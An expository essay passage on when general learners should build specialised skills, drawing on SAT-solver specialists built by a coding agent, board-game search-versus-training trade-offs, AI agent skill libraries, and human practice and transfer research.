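People who favour one general learner can say that a single short program will eventually solve any problem that has a checkable answer and a program that finds it, and that one model can learn many related tasks from far fewer examples than separate models would need. They can't say that any learner is best at every possible problem, or that a short program could learn every complicated pattern. More computing power helps little if the learner only searches, because a computer 1,000 times faster lets Levin search reach programs only about 10 bits longer in the same time. Sutton's case for methods that use more computation must therefore rest mostly on learning, which can make the right programs more likely.

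The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that breadth makes a system worse at real tasks, because they give equal weight to problems that never occur. A stronger argument for specialists is that knowledge of a task is extremely valuable. In the Levin search example, 17 bits of it cut the time by a factor of 131,072. But a general learner can acquire such knowledge from experience, so this argument supports having specialised skills, whether people or a general learner builds them.

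The idea that general intelligence makes its own specialised skills fits these results well, but only if we accept that general intelligence relies on assumptions and that experience can't make it better at learning everything. In the test described earlier, volunteers learn ten tasks and then try an unrelated eleventh. If the eleventh shared no structure with the first ten, there would be no mathematical reason to expect volunteers to learn it faster. For the test to work, the tasks have to look different but share a deeper structure, as the Towers of Hanoi and the rows of ones and twos do.

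## How many uses repay the cost of building a specialist?

A general learner can discover the structure of a family of problems and build a fast specialist for it, but the theorems don't establish what this costs in practice. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) measured the cost in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* by having a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, build specialists for 189 families of logic problems.

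All of these are *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, problems. A SAT formula joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to choose which statements are true so that the whole formula is true, or to prove that no choice works. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)" is true when B and C are true. Adding "and not C" makes it impossible to satisfy. Three statements have eight possible combinations of true and false, and 100 have about 10^30.

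Engineers translate many other problems into SAT, such as checking whether two circuit designs always give the same output, or finding which versions of several software packages will work together. They then run a general-purpose program called a solver. Researchers have been improving these solvers for decades and have held competitions for them since 2002.

A general solver must accept any formula, so it can't assume much about where the formula came from. One family of formulas in the study is about placing rooks on a chessboard. The general solver receives a long list of true-or-false statements that don't mention chess. The specialist recovers the board from the list, finds that the formula requires more rooks than the rows can hold, and proves there is no solution.

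### How the comparison worked

For each family, the agent received 80% of the formulas to study. The researchers held out the other 20% for the final comparison, so a program that had merely memorised answers would fail. The agent had two hours of working time, no web access, and up to ten chances to send a draft to a test server, which returned results only for the training formulas. The finished specialists did about as well on the held-out formulas as on the training ones.

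The solvers' answers could be checked without trusting the agent's code. If a solver produces a solution, a checker can put the values into the formula and test whether it is true. If a solver reports that there is no solution, it has to supply a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. When the researchers ran the specialists on each other's families, these checks caught one real error, in which a solver lost minus signs that fell at the edge of a 64-kilobyte block of input, turning "not A" into "A".

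The researchers compared each specialist with one of the overall winners of the last four SAT competitions. For each family, they picked whichever of the four did best on the training formulas, so the general solver was suited to that family. A solver's score was its average time per formula. Each attempt stopped after 600 seconds, and an unsolved formula counted as 1,200 seconds.

The specialists won on 121 of the 189 families, or 64%. Their scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better when the time to check the answers was counted for both sides. On 32 families they were more than 1,000 times better before checking time was counted. Counting it sometimes reversed the result. In a family called purdom-instances, the specialist went from 917 times better to nearly four times worse, because it had found a quick way to write proofs that took a very long time to check.

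The 12-fold average is a geometric mean and doesn't describe a typical family. Three families with ratios of 1,000, 2 and 1 would have a geometric mean of 12.6 (the cube root of their product), although only one of them improved much. The average also uses the best of three specialists for each family, built in separate runs with different proof formats. A single run took 1.5 hours, cost $37 and gave a 4.4-fold improvement on average, so three runs cost about $111. The first draft in each run took 28 minutes and $11 and was already 1.7 times better than the general solver.

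The agent chose known algorithms that suited the family and implemented them efficiently, rather than inventing new ones. About 61% of the specialists could build a solution or proof directly from the structure they had recovered. About 58% used the search method found in nearly all modern solvers, usually alongside another technique.

An experiment comparing ways to write the formulas suggests that recovering the original problem is the important step. A requirement such as "exactly two of these must be true" has several translations into SAT, and researchers have spent years finding compact ones that help general solvers. On a puzzle about fitting pigeons into holes, the plainest and bulkiest translation was among the worst for general solvers but produced the fastest specialist. Green and colleagues suspect that a clever translation makes it harder for the agent to recognise the original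 puzzle.

### From 113 uses to 2,000

Suppose a general solver takes 60 seconds per formula, a specialist takes 12, and the specialist takes 90 minutes to build. Each use saves 48 seconds, so by the break-even rule the specialist has repaid its build time after

5,400 / (60 − 12) = 112.5 uses,

which means on the 113th formula.

Green and colleagues found a much higher threshold. They simulated machines with 1 to 64 processor cores and workloads of one to a million formulas, and compared running a general solver straight away with building a specialist first. The workload had to exceed 2,000 formulas before building a specialist was the best choice for most families on every size of machine.

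The difference arises partly because the threshold depends on how many seconds a specialist saves, and a specialist can be several times faster yet save little time. If the general solver takes 3 seconds and the specialist 0.6, the specialist is five times as fast but saves only 2.4 seconds per use, so it needs 2,250 uses to break even. Many families also gained less than fivefold. A specialist that takes 50 seconds instead of 60 needs 540 uses, and on families where the agent failed to beat the general solver, no number of uses is enough to break even.

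Large machines raise the threshold further. A 64-core machine can run the general solver on 64 formulas at once, so in the 90 minutes it takes to build a specialist, it could solve 5,760 formulas at a minute each. In the first example, the break-even number rises from 113 to 7,200. This overstates the effect, because extra cores also speed up the testing of draft solvers, though they don't help the agent think or write code faster. On more families, it was better to put the first draft to work on half of the cores while the agent went on improving it than to wait for the finished specialist.

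Some of the simulation's assumptions favour specialists. Each unsolved formula adds a penalty of 1,200 seconds, so a specialist that solves formulas the general solver can't may be worth building even if it is used only a few times.

The answer changes again if the builder measures savings in money. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, $37 buys 740 core-hours of computing. A specialist that saves 48 seconds per use would have to run 55,500 times to save $37. A company with an engineer waiting for each answer would value the 48 seconds far more, and might break even within a day.

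### A shuffled formula and five real systems

On the coloring-clique family, the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solver. One of the family's eleven formulas is a shuffled copy, with its statements renamed and its parts reordered. By chance, that formula ended up in the held-out set, and the training set had no shuffled formulas. The agent had no reason to expect shuffling, so it built a solver that depended on the usual order. Without the shuffled formula, the specialist was 14 times better than the general solver, or twice as good with checking.

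The failure was unusual, since only two families had scores more than ten times worse. It is also easy to guard against if a specialist can detect formulas that don't fit. About 97% of the specialists included such a check, and most stopped quickly when given formulas from other families. A user could then send those formulas to a general solver and lose very little time. The check is much less useful when an unfamiliar formula passes it and the specialist then gets stuck.

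Green and colleagues also tried the method on five real systems that rely on SAT. They collected formulas from each system, built a specialist for them, and used it on new jobs in place of the usual solver. The table gives the specialist's speed as a multiple of the usual solver's on the jobs that both finished, so 0.5 means half as fast.

| System and native tool | Task | Speed without checking | Speed with checking | New jobs the specialist finished without checking |
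|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Comparing circuits | 3.47 | 2.17 | 8 of 16 |
| ORFS | Comparing circuits | 2.81 | 1.21 | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC | Checking C programs | 0.38 | 0.11 | 14 of 15 |
| Kani | Checking Rust programs | 0.76 | 0.59 | 4 of 7 |
| Conda, with pycosat | Choosing software packages | 1.20 | 0.89 | 3 of 4 |
| Conda, with libmamba | Choosing software packages | 0.053 | 0.040 | 3 of 4 |

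The specialists clearly helped with comparing circuits, although they couldn't handle half of the new OpenTitan jobs. They slowed program checking. Some of these results rest on very few jobs, including only one or two plans for Conda.

The saving in the break-even rule has to come from the whole job, and a test of one component can badly overestimate it. Kani is the most instructive case. The specialist was more than ten times as good as the general solvers on held-out formulas from Kani, but it made the whole system slower when it was added. Kani's usual solver keeps what it has learned from one formula to the next, while the specialist started from scratch each time. The specialist also spent time writing proofs that Kani doesn't normally require. Conda's faster tool, libmamba, is also a specialist, and a much better one, because it uses a solver made for package dependencies.

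### A general solver made of specialists

Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their prototype specialists into one general-purpose solver, which they report won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. "SAT" here probably refers to the ranking on formulas that have a solution, as it did in the competition's 2025 results.

It wasn't the overall title. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), written by a research group that took part, satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track, solving 276 formulas. It is also one of the four general solvers in the specialisation study. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated solvers competed in separate sub-tracks and were excluded from the regular prizes. But the standard for winning may still have been high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军*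 (2026) that AI-tuned solvers could win only by outperforming the best solver made without AI.

So a collection of specialists can apparently compete with general solvers on the problems general solvers are built for, at least when the formulas have solutions. This is a small version of Drexler's collection of services, and it avoids the main difficulty with that idea, which is getting several specialists to coordinate. Only one specialist has to recognise a SAT formula, and a checker can verify the answer.

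### Trading search for training

For SAT, the agent wrote each specialist as a separate program. In board games, a single system can shift gradually between working out moves during play and using what it learned in training, which makes the trade-off easier to measure.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search explored where they might lead and usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the network toward the moves the search had found, so the next round of search started from better suggestions.

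The finished system had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its first suggestion without any search, had a rating of 3,055. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. Taken literally, this gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete system. But the network alone was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion. Training had therefore replaced the search that the earlier system needed, though adding search still made the new system much stronger.

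In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra training can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of various sizes with the same method, saved copies during training, and varied how much the copies searched before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

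Jones was surprised that the rate was so close to even, since search during play had seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the moves in every position that might come up.

His exchange rate also makes it possible to calculate how much training is worthwhile. Suppose training takes 3 hours, and the network then needs 1.5 seconds of search per move on the same computer. Ten times as much training takes 27 more hours, or 97,200 seconds, and cuts the search to 0.1 seconds per move. It breaks even after

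97,200 / 1.4 ≈ 69,000 moves.

Another tenfold increase in training takes 270 more hours and saves 0.093 seconds per move, so it breaks even after about 10.4 million moves. Each further step takes 10 times as long and saves a fifteenth as much time per move, so it takes 150 times as many moves to break even. This is why it rarely makes sense to train until no search is left. A program that will play a thousand games should search more and train less than one that will play a billion.

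The size of the network matters too. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted a formula to two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the formula also applies to Go, AlphaGo Zero would have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the best network for a given amount of training may be too slow to use in timed games.

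The strongest chess engines combine search with a learned judgment of each position. Stockfish 16, for example, uses a specialised network designed to be very fast. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) instead trained large networks on Stockfish's assessments of positions from 10 million games. The largest network played at grandmaster level online without looking ahead, by choosing the move with the best predicted result, but it was still an imperfect copy of Stockfish. The computation needed to build the network also includes Stockfish's searches, because they produced every assessment it learned from.

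A network may find things that search tends to miss. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognises a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out forever. Searching a few moves further doesn't help much, because the stronger side still appears to be ahead at the end of every line. The network found the only move that led to a draw, but a handful of chosen positions can't show how often this happens.

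Developers of language models face a similar choice between training a larger model and running a smaller one for longer on each answer. In research presented in 2025, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, using the same total computation for each. On problems that the small model could sometimes solve, running it for longer could produce better results than a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, training a larger model usually worked better. It also worked better when the model had to answer many questions, because training happens only once, while the extra computation is repeated for every question.

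In Hex, Jones could replace training with search at a steady rate, but a small language model that has no workable approach to a problem gains little from more attempts. Stored instructions can sometimes replace extra thinking too, as Singh and colleagues found with household tasks, but those instructions came from earlier attempts that also used computation.

### When a stored skill makes everything slower

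The break-even rule assumes that a specialist takes no resources when it isn't being used. This is false for programs that learn rules, because they also spend time checking rules that turn out not to apply. This wasted time causes the utility problem mentioned earlier.

In 1988 Steven Minton, who worked on a planning program called PRODIGY, proposed a way to decide whether a rule was worth keeping. Its value is

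(time saved when it applies × how often it applies) − average time spent checking it.

Suppose a rule applies to one problem in 100 and saves 2 seconds when it does, an average of 0.02 seconds per problem. If checking the rule takes 0.05 seconds per problem, the program loses 0.03 seconds per problem on average, and a thousand such rules would add 30 seconds to each problem. Even if the rule is correct and took no time to learn, it has no break-even number, because the losses grow with the number of problems. To avoid this, Minton had the program estimate the value of each rule and delete those that took more time than they saved.

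Deleting rules works less well if a single useful rule can take extremely long to check. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described this problem in Soar, a program designed as a general model of intelligence. When Soar solved part of a problem, it stored the result as a rule, called a *chunk*, so that it wouldn't have to reason through the same thing again. Chunks reduced the number of reasoning steps, but some, called *expensive chunks*, took so long to check that Soar became slower overall.

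Suppose, for example, that a chunk applies if a chain of roads links the current junction to one with a petrol station, and that each junction connects to four others. To check for a chain of four roads, the program may have to consider 4⁴ = 256 combinations. For ten roads, there are about a million. The program now does much the same search to check whether the chunk applies as it used to do when reasoning about the route.

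Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom solved this by limiting what a chunk could express. If each condition, such as "the junction to the north", can match in only one way, a chain of ten roads takes only ten checks. But each chunk then covers fewer cases, so the program needs more of them. Compiling a skill in its most general form can still be a mistake, because working out whether it applies may take as much search as the skill was supposed to save.

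### Libraries of skills for AI agents

Developers now give language-model agents libraries of written skills. A *skill* here is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts or examples. The agent can open the folder when it needs it, and the model doesn't change. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million such skills in public collections and tested how much good ones help.

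The study used 87 realistic tasks, such as analysing company filings and detecting network intrusions. Each of 18 combinations of model and software attempted every task with and without skills that people had selected for it, and automatic tests checked whether the agent had succeeded. Each skill had to give expertise for a whole class of problems, because a skill that contained the answer to one task would have made the comparison meaningless.

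With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). One would expect this if the models had already learned more about programming and mathematics in training. A weak model with skills slightly outperformed some stronger models without them.

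The skills made the agents worse on 13 of the tasks. Some skills described a correct but far too elaborate procedure, and others replaced a simpler approach that the agent would have chosen on its own. These losses were small, at most 7.4 points on any task.

Larger libraries helped less, even in this favourable setting. Tasks that came with one skill improved by 18.0 points and those with two or three by 19.0, but those with four or more improved by only 10.1. Long, exhaustive instructions gave almost no benefit. Tasks that need many skills or long instructions may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the extra material. The results do fit the idea that an agent performs worse when it reads material it doesn't need.

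Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skills, but each task came only with skills chosen for it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder in stages. In the easiest condition, the agent had instructions to load all the skills that people had selected for the task. In others, it had to decide which skills to load, pick the useful ones from a set that included distractors, or search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially as the conditions got harder, even though the right skills were still available.

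This resembles the utility problem, except that an agent can't practically read its whole library. The typical skill in Li and colleagues' sample has about 1,200 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so 34,000 skills of that length would have about 41 million. The agent has to rely on short descriptions and a search tool, and a large library leads to wrong choices more than lost time. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey of this research, suggests spotting poor skills early to reduce the amount of text that agents process. Minton did something similar with PRODIGY's rules.

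### Can a model write its own skills?

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write their own specialised skills instead of having people write them. In three of their combinations, each agent first wrote skills for a task and then tried to solve it using only those. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. On the same combinations, the skills that people had selected raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

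An earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), also found no benefit, but the loss was smaller, at 1.3 points. The two versions used different sets of tasks and models, so the larger loss in the later version doesn't show that newer models are worse at writing skills.

The run records point to several causes. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from solving the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence. If a model is wrong about a file format's layout, writing the layout down doesn't correct the error and may make the model less likely to check.

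The test also put self-written skills at a disadvantage. The agent wrote them before it had tried the task, so it had no new experience to record. It then used them on that task alone, so all the work of writing them went towards a single use. People wrote the selected skills from experience with similar work, and that experience is a large part of what makes a skill useful.

Self-written skills do much better when the agent can learn from results. Singh and colleagues' agent wrote its instructions after reading records of dozens of earlier tasks, and those instructions improved another model's performance on new household tasks. The agents that wrote the SAT specialists had even better feedback, because the server measured each draft on the training formulas and rejected wrong answers. Across 567 runs, they wrote more than 5,700 different solvers, and Green and colleagues kept the best from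 each run, discarding about nine in ten.

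## Do people turn general reasoning into specialised skills?

The coding agents that wrote SAT solvers improved their drafts over many attempts, and people also acquire skills by repeating a task. If people turn general reasoning into specialised skills, someone who has practised a task enough should no longer need the general reasoning a beginner uses, and the skill should help little with unrelated tasks.

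### Spotting letters with and without searching

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, trained four people to spot letters. Before each trial, the person saw four consonants to look for. They then saw 20 frames, each showing two consonants for 200 milliseconds. In half the trials, one of the four targets appeared. Comparing both letters with all four targets takes eight comparisons per frame, which leaves 25 milliseconds for each.

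For each person, the targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters from the other half. People found just over half of the targets at first and about 90% after 1,500 trials, while their false alarms dropped from about 12% to 3%. For the first 600 trials or so, they all reported silently rehearsing the four letters. Later they only glanced at them. After another 600 trials with frames of only 120 milliseconds, they found about 82% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that someone still comparing letters one at a time would need 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well.

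They concluded that people had switched from *controlled search*, which checks items one after another and takes up attention, to *automatic detection*, in which a target attracts attention by itself. In related experiments, showing more letters or giving people more targets to look for made controlled search much harder but hardly affected automatic detection.

Practice alone didn't make detection automatic. When any letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, people were still searching after 24 sessions of about an hour each. In another condition, the letters belonged to two fixed groups of four, but either group could supply the targets. People learned the groups and looked for a whole group at once, so looking for four targets became no harder than looking for two. They were still searching, but their learned skill with the groups made the search more efficient.

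When the researchers swapped the targets and distractors after 2,100 trials, people found fewer targets than they had as beginners, because the old targets kept attracting their attention. They had first found 90% of the targets after about 900 trials, but after the swap they needed about 2,100 to reach that level again. In another experiment, people had practised finding digits among consonants, or the reverse, for roughly 20,000 trials. They caught both targets about 80% of the time before the targets and distractors were swapped and 20% afterwards. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference.

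They knew exactly what had changed, so general reasoning should have let them adjust at once. They couldn't, which is good evidence that they were using a stored skill. Replacing that skill also took more than twice as much practice as building the first one. This makes specialising riskier than in the earlier break-even example, which assumed that replacing an outdated specialist takes as much effort as building the original.

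### How quickly does practice help?

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that practice follows the same mathematical pattern in a wide range of tasks. In its simplest form, their *power law of practice* is

T = a × N^(−b),

where T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time on the first attempt, and b determines how quickly the person improves. If a task takes 10 seconds at first and b is 0.4, it takes 7.6 seconds on the second attempt, 5.7 on the fourth and 1.6 on the hundredth. Each doubling of practice saves about 24%. That takes one extra attempt at the beginning, but 500 extra attempts after the 500th.

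Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, simulated a possible cause using a task with 1,023 different signals. In the version people performed, any combination of ten lights could come on, and they had to press the matching keys. The simulated learner stores patterns it has met as chunks, an idea that Soar later used for reasoning. A chunk for the state of two lights helps with about a quarter of the combinations, but a chunk for all ten helps with only one. The learner therefore uses small chunks often early on, then waits longer and longer for a chance to use the large ones.

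The power law may partly result from averaging. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues describe earlier work finding that an exponential curve fits individuals better. On such a curve, a learner closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in each period. *Playing off the curve* gives the example of a chess player who starts with a rating of 1,000, will eventually reach 1,500, and gains 20% of the missing points each year. That is 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third.

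Suppose two people each start 8 seconds slower than they will eventually be. One halves this extra time every 10 trials and the other every 100. In the first 10 trials, their average extra time falls by 28%. After 100 trials, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average falls by only about 7% in the next 10. The average curve flattens as a power law would, even though each person improves at a constant percentage rate.

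Neither curve is right for everyone, because both assume that progress slows steadily. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves with 500 measurements each. Several power laws joined together fitted much better than one, even after allowing for the extra complexity. People typically got slightly worse at the joins and then did better than before, as one would expect if they had dropped a familiar method for a better one they hadn't yet mastered.

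### Calculating the answer or remembering it

We can't infer what people store from their smooth improvement. Two theories from the 1980s differ on this, and mental arithmetic with letters illustrates how. To solve G + 4, a person counts four letters forward from G, through H, I and J, to K.

John Anderson proposed that people begin with instructions in memory, such as "to add a number to a letter, count forward that many letters". They carry these out using general rules for following instructions, which is slow because they have to keep recalling what to do next. With practice, the mind builds the instruction into a rule for this task, so the person no longer has to recall it. The mind also merges steps that regularly follow each other. Anderson called this process *knowledge compilation*. The resulting rule applies to any letter, so practising G + 4 should also help with P + 4.

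Gordon Logan's *instance theory* also starts with a slow method that is sure to work, as a Simon Fraser University lecture outlines. Each time people use it, they store a memory of that particular case, such as "G + 4 is K". The next time they see G + 4, they start counting while the stored memories race to supply the answer, and whichever finishes first wins. More memories make a fast one more likely. Suppose each memory takes a random time between 1 and 5 seconds to come to mind. With n memories, the fastest takes on average

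1 + 4 / (n + 1) seconds,

which is 3 seconds with one memory, 2 with three and 1.25 with 15. These shrinking gains look much like a practice curve, although nobody has improved at counting.

Testing people on new problems can help distinguish the theories. In 1991 Logan and Stuart Klapp had people practise this task with one set of letters until adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, which suggests that they had stopped counting. When the letters were new, adding larger numbers took longer again. People who memorised the answers also stopped needing to count, and did so much sooner. Both results favour the theory that the skill comes from stored instances.

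Other evidence favours rules. A rule that turns G + 4 into K doesn't help anyone work backwards from K, whereas a remembered fact could be used in both directions. Anderson and Jon Fincham found in 1994 that people who repeatedly used a relationship in one direction gradually became faster in that direction than in the other. Typists can also quickly type names they have never seen, which memories of whole words can't explain.

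People probably use both remembered answers and rules, depending on how often the same problem comes up. There are only 100 multiplications of two single digits, so a child can practise each one many times and remember the answers. There are 8,100 multiplications of two two-digit numbers, so a child who did 8,100 practice problems would see each one only once on average. A rule is much more useful there, and it also helps with problems the child has never seen.

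### Learning quickly or doing several things at once

Practised skills are efficient, but people don't build separate ones at first. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* that building them from the start would take too long.

Suppose someone has to name the colour of an object and press a key for its shape. They could learn to do this using one internal representation of colour for all colour tasks and one of shape for all shape tasks. Anything they learn about recognising colours then helps with every colour task. But the colour representation also connects to the keys, and the shape representation to speech, so if the person does both tasks at once, colour can interfere with the key press and shape with the spoken answer. Separate representations for each task avoid this, but the person has to learn each one from scratch.

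In their model, a learner faces α tasks on each trial. With separate representations it does them all at once and earns 1 point for each success. With shared ones it does them in turn, and each place further back in the queue costs another C points. Successes on four tasks would earn 1, 1 − C, 1 − 2C and 1 − 3C. If the learner never makes mistakes, doing α tasks in turn therefore earns

α − C × α(α − 1)/2.

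A real learner makes mistakes, especially early on. For each strategy, the model adds up the chance of success per task over all trials, usually giving later trials less weight. This weighting is called *discounting*. Let r be the total for separate representations divided by the total for shared ones. The learner does equally well with either when

C = 2 × E[α] × (1 − r) / E[α(α − 1)],

where E means the average over trials. If C is lower than this, shared representations earn more. If it is higher, separate ones do.

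In the example that Sagiv and colleagues simulated, a trial has one task with probability 0.7, and two, three or four tasks with probability 0.1 each. The average number of tasks is

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

Waiting in the queue costs C in total with two tasks, 3C with three and 6C with four, an average of 0.1 × (1 + 3 + 6) × C = C per trial. Shared representations therefore earn 1.6 − C per trial for a perfect performer. This has to equal 1.6 × r for the strategies to tie, so the break-even cost is

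C = 1.6 × (1 − r).

For r = 0.53, this is about 0.75. With that penalty, the second task in the queue is worth only a quarter of a point, and the third and fourth lose points. A trial with four tasks loses half a point overall, even if the learner gets everything right. Shared representations still do as well as separate ones, because most trials have only one task and sharing lets the learner become good at it sooner.

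The value of 0.53 comes from a learner that has 1,000 trials and masters shared representations around trial 200 and separate ones around trial 400. Each trial counts about 0.26% less than the one before. (The paper's formula has a stray minus sign that would make later trials count more, but its published result fits the version in which they count less.) Without discounting, the shared strategy has about 800 good trials and the separate one 600, so r = 0.75 and the break-even cost is only 0.4. With 10,000 trials, r would be about 0.98 and the break-even cost 0.03, so even a tiny cost of waiting would make separate representations worthwhile. The break-even rule applies here too, with the slower learning as the build cost.

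In the simulations, the learner had to estimate from experience how fast it would improve. It still chose shared representations most of the time across a broad range of settings. But the researchers set the learning curves themselves, and practice with one kind of representation did not improve the other. People may well turn shared representations into separate ones as they practise.

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in neural networks that had to learn. A simulated drone had four tasks, each pairing one input (a location or an image) with one output (where something was or what it was). The networks tended to develop shared representations when trained on one task at a time and separate ones when trained on several at once. Whether representations are shared or separate therefore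 depends on the kind of practice as well as the amount.

### Separate skills in the brain

Kelly Garner and Paul Dux tested this idea in 2015 by scanning 100 people at the start and end of a week of training. One group did 3,024 trials of two simple tasks, sometimes separately and sometimes together. A control group practised a visual-spatial task instead. After training, the two tasks produced more distinct patterns of brain activity in the first group, but not in the control group. Their university reported that the people whose patterns separated most also improved most at multitasking (University of Queensland, 2015).

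A later study with Dux as an author didn't reproduce this link. In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) trained 178 people, most of them on similar pairs of tasks, and gave some of them weak electrical stimulation through the scalp. A computer program identified which single task a person was doing from their brain activity, and higher accuracy meant more distinct patterns. Changes in accuracy barely correlated with improvement at multitasking (0.12). But this was a weaker test, because training was about a third as long as in the 2015 study and none of the stimulated groups became meaningfully better at doing two tasks at once compared with doing one.

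The same study offers some support for the other half of the trade-off, that sharing helps transfer. Among people who received stimulation on the left side, those whose patterns became less distinct improved more at an untrained task, finding a T among Ls. This link appeared in only a few of the 41 brain regions tested. People who received the same stimulation on the right side also got better at finding the T, but their improvement wasn't linked to less distinct patterns, and there was no convincing gain on the other untrained tasks.

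Much longer training produced a clearer change. Patrick Cox and colleagues had people sort pictures of cars into two meaningless categories more than 30,000 times over five to ten weeks. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* reports that after the first 6,000 trials, sorting relied on the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate decisions. By the end, an area that recognises objects distinguished the categories in less than 200 milliseconds and communicated less with the prefrontal cortex. People also got better at sorting cars while watching for coloured discs at the edge of the screen, and those with a larger drop in communication between the two areas improved more.

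This is close to the test described earlier, in which a second task occupies the general process to show whether a practised skill still works without it. It is the most direct evidence here that a skill can move away from the system that first supported it, but *Your Brain Really Can Learn to Multitask, And Scientists Just Revealed How*, from ScienceAlert, reports that the brain scans covered only 11 people. The skill can't have been inborn, because nobody evolved to divide these cars into these categories. Burkart and colleagues would call it a secondary module.

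### How far does practice spread?

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The improvement carried over only partly and unevenly. They concluded that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

Modern training studies have mostly found that people improve at the task they practise but not at others. In *Intensive working memory training produces functional changes in large-scale frontoparietal networks* (2016), one group spent 20 sessions on a demanding memory task, following two streams of information and reporting whenever an item matched one from several steps earlier. Another group practised tracking moving objects. Both groups made large, lasting gains on their own task, but the gains didn't transfer. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training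 leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* reports the same for multitasking, even though the untrained tasks also required people to choose between actions.

The second group in the memory study matters because people may do better on a test simply from taking it twice, or try harder because they expect training to have helped. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of this kind of memory training and estimated that it raised reasoning scores by the equivalent of three or four IQ points. The following year, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme published a larger analysis, covering 145 comparisons. People improved on other memory tests, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. Giovanni Sala and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019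 after combining meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including music and video games. Once they allowed for people's expectations and for unpublished studies that found no benefit, the effect on skills unlike those trained was close to zero.

School is the main exception. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people. Some of the data compared people who had to stay in school longer because of a change in the law with people who didn't. An extra year of education raised IQ scores by roughly one to five points. That could mean broad training improves a general ability in a way that a few weeks of practising one task can't. But schools also teach vocabulary, arithmetic and how to take tests, which can help directly with an IQ test, so a higher score doesn't show that someone would learn an unrelated skill faster.

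### Does intelligence matter less to experts?

If people no longer need general reasoning once they have learned a skill, intelligence should predict beginners' performance better than experts'. Phillip Ackerman's experiments in the 1980s suggested that this depends on the task. The link between general ability and performance weakened with practice when the right responses stayed the same, but remained strong when they kept changing. This fits the letter experiments, where people could stop searching only if the targets stayed the same.

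The pattern is similar in chess. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between reasoning ability and chess skill among unranked players, but only about half that among ranked ones. However, people who find chess difficult may give up before they get a ranking. If most of the remaining players reason well, differences in reasoning will predict skill less well, even if they all still rely on it.

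At work, intelligence seems to matter as much for experienced people as for beginners. David Hambrick, Burgoyne and Frederick Oswald analysed the performance of about 10,000 people in 31 military jobs. Scores on a test of verbal and mathematical ability predicted performance about equally well however long people had served.

The continuing advantage of intelligence is compatible with the idea that experts rely on compiled skills. A job isn't a single skill, and a mechanic may tighten a bolt automatically but still have to reason about an engine that makes a strange noise. Intelligence could also matter because it helps people build skills faster. A mechanic who learns repairs twice as fast as a colleague will know twice as many after the same training, even if both carry out each repair equally well and without much thought. Since either explanation could account for the advantage, we can't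 infer from it how much reasoning experts still do.

### What narrow transfer means for the three views

Narrow transfer counts against the view that people rely on one universal method, because improving that method through practice on one task should help with all the others. As with chess positions and Go, practice may only supply knowledge about one task and leave the method unchanged, but that doesn't explain why people did worse than beginners after the targets and distractors changed places. People using a universal method that needed only new information would have adapted as soon as they heard about the swap.

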